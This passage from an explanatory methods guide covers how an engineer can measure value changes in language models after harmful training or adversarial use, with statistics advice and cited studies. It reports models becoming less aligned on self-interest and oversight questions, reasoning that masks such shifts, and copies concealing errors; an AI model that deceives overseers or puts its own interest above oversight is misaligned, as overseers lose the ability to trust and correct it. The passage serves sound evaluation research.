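*Blind scoring.* Kaplan argues that a scorer's errors cancel if they are the same before and after a change. They won't cancel if the scorer knows that a reply comes from the adversarial group and judges it more harshly. The engineer should therefore hide each copy's group and remove remarks that reveal it, such as a mention of the journal. Someone should also check the scorer, as Kaplan and an AI assistant did by labeling a sample of replies without seeing the automated scorer's labels. The two sets of labels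 agreed on 96 percent of the replies that took a clear position.

It helps to ask each question in several wordings, because one odd phrase can decide the answer. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common answer to a question about homosexuality under only 4 of 29 versions of the system prompt. Kaplan had another language model write six wordings of each question about self-interest and oversight. Wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan counts them as one piece of evidence, and criticizes a well-known evaluation that relied on many replies to only eight questions. Treating similar answers as separate evidence can make results look far more certain than they are. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analyzing evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times as large as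 those researchers usually report.

*Reasoning settings.* Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and switching this on can hide a change in values. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest only 1.2 points less often than the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights fell 30 points behind. An engineer should test every copy with reasoning on and off. Kaplan's study covers only two small models, so the gap may differ in larger ones.

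The engineer assigns the identical copies to servers and dates at random because readings may vary with where and when a copy runs. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If all the adversarial copies ran on one server, the engineer couldn't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the server.

*Comparisons stated in advance.* Three pairs of models and three pairs of histories give nine possible differences in response, and the largest of them will usually look more impressive than it is. Kaplan's preliminary run suggested that harmful training reduced aligned answers about self-interest by 18 points. When he chose that trait for further study and wrote new questions, the drop was 12 points. A medical guideline, *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, covers trials that cross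 two treatments. It asks researchers to define each main comparison, to say how they handle the other treatment, and to say whether they allowed for an interaction when they chose the sample size. For the imaginary experiment, the engineer could write down the following comparisons before starting and fill in the last column afterward:

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does pressure change model 3 more than routine work does? | 11 − 3 | 8 ± 3.6 |
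| Does pressure change model 3 more than model 2? | (11 − 3) − (4 − 2) | 6 ± 5.0 |
| Does pressure change these three models on average? | 6 − 2 | 4 ± 2.1 |
| Does pressure change models in general? | 6 − 2, with the models as a sample | 4 ± 8.6 |

The engineer should also calculate the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the effect size a study would detect 80 percent of the time. With two models and two histories, that is about 3.5 points for the main effect of history and 7.1 points for the interaction. If a 5-point difference between models in the effect of history would change the company's decision, ten copies per cell are too few.

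### What the engineer can report

The main result should be the table of nine averages, with a margin of error of 2.5 points for each. Each row is one model's reaction norm. The engineer can use the table to report, for example, that the adversarial history raised model 3's score by 11 points (between 8.5 and 13.5) and model 2's by 4 (between 1.5 and 6.5). The engineer can also report that pressure changed model 3 more than model 2.

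A result near zero should be reported with a limit on how large the real change could be. Model 1 rose by 1 point after routine work, and following Kaplan's method, the engineer can say that any change was probably smaller than about 3 points in either direction. Ten copies are too few to show that there was no change at all.

Several other sentences would be tempting but wrong:

- "Training caused 41 percent of model 3's change." Like a heritability, the 41 percent describes differences among the averages, not any one score.
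- "Adversarial use makes language models more deceptive." Three models are too few to support this, as the margin of 8.6 points shows.
- "Journals are as harmful as pressure." The averages are the same, but model 2 rose by 9 points with a journal and by 4 under pressure.
- "Model 1 is stable." Its score rose by 3 points under pressure, give or take 2.5, and the engineer tried only three histories.

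If the outcome is a yes or no for each copy, the usual margins can be badly wrong. If none of ten copies conceals the error, the standard formula gives a margin of zero, yet the true rate could be as high as about 30 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The engineer can use exact methods for small samples instead.

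The engineer should also publish the spread of scores in each cell, because a history may change how much copies vary as well as their average score. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, found that fine-tuning models on personal essays reduced the variability of their questionnaire answers by about 15 to 33 percent. If the spread differs between cells, the single standard deviation of 4 used above would be wrong for some of them.

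Finally, the engineer should report how many copies failed to answer. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into Qwen's context, Qwen's answers on self-interest hardly changed, but it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of space. With correct exchanges, it answered every question. An engineer who dropped the unanswered questions without mentioning them would have reported that the history had no effect.
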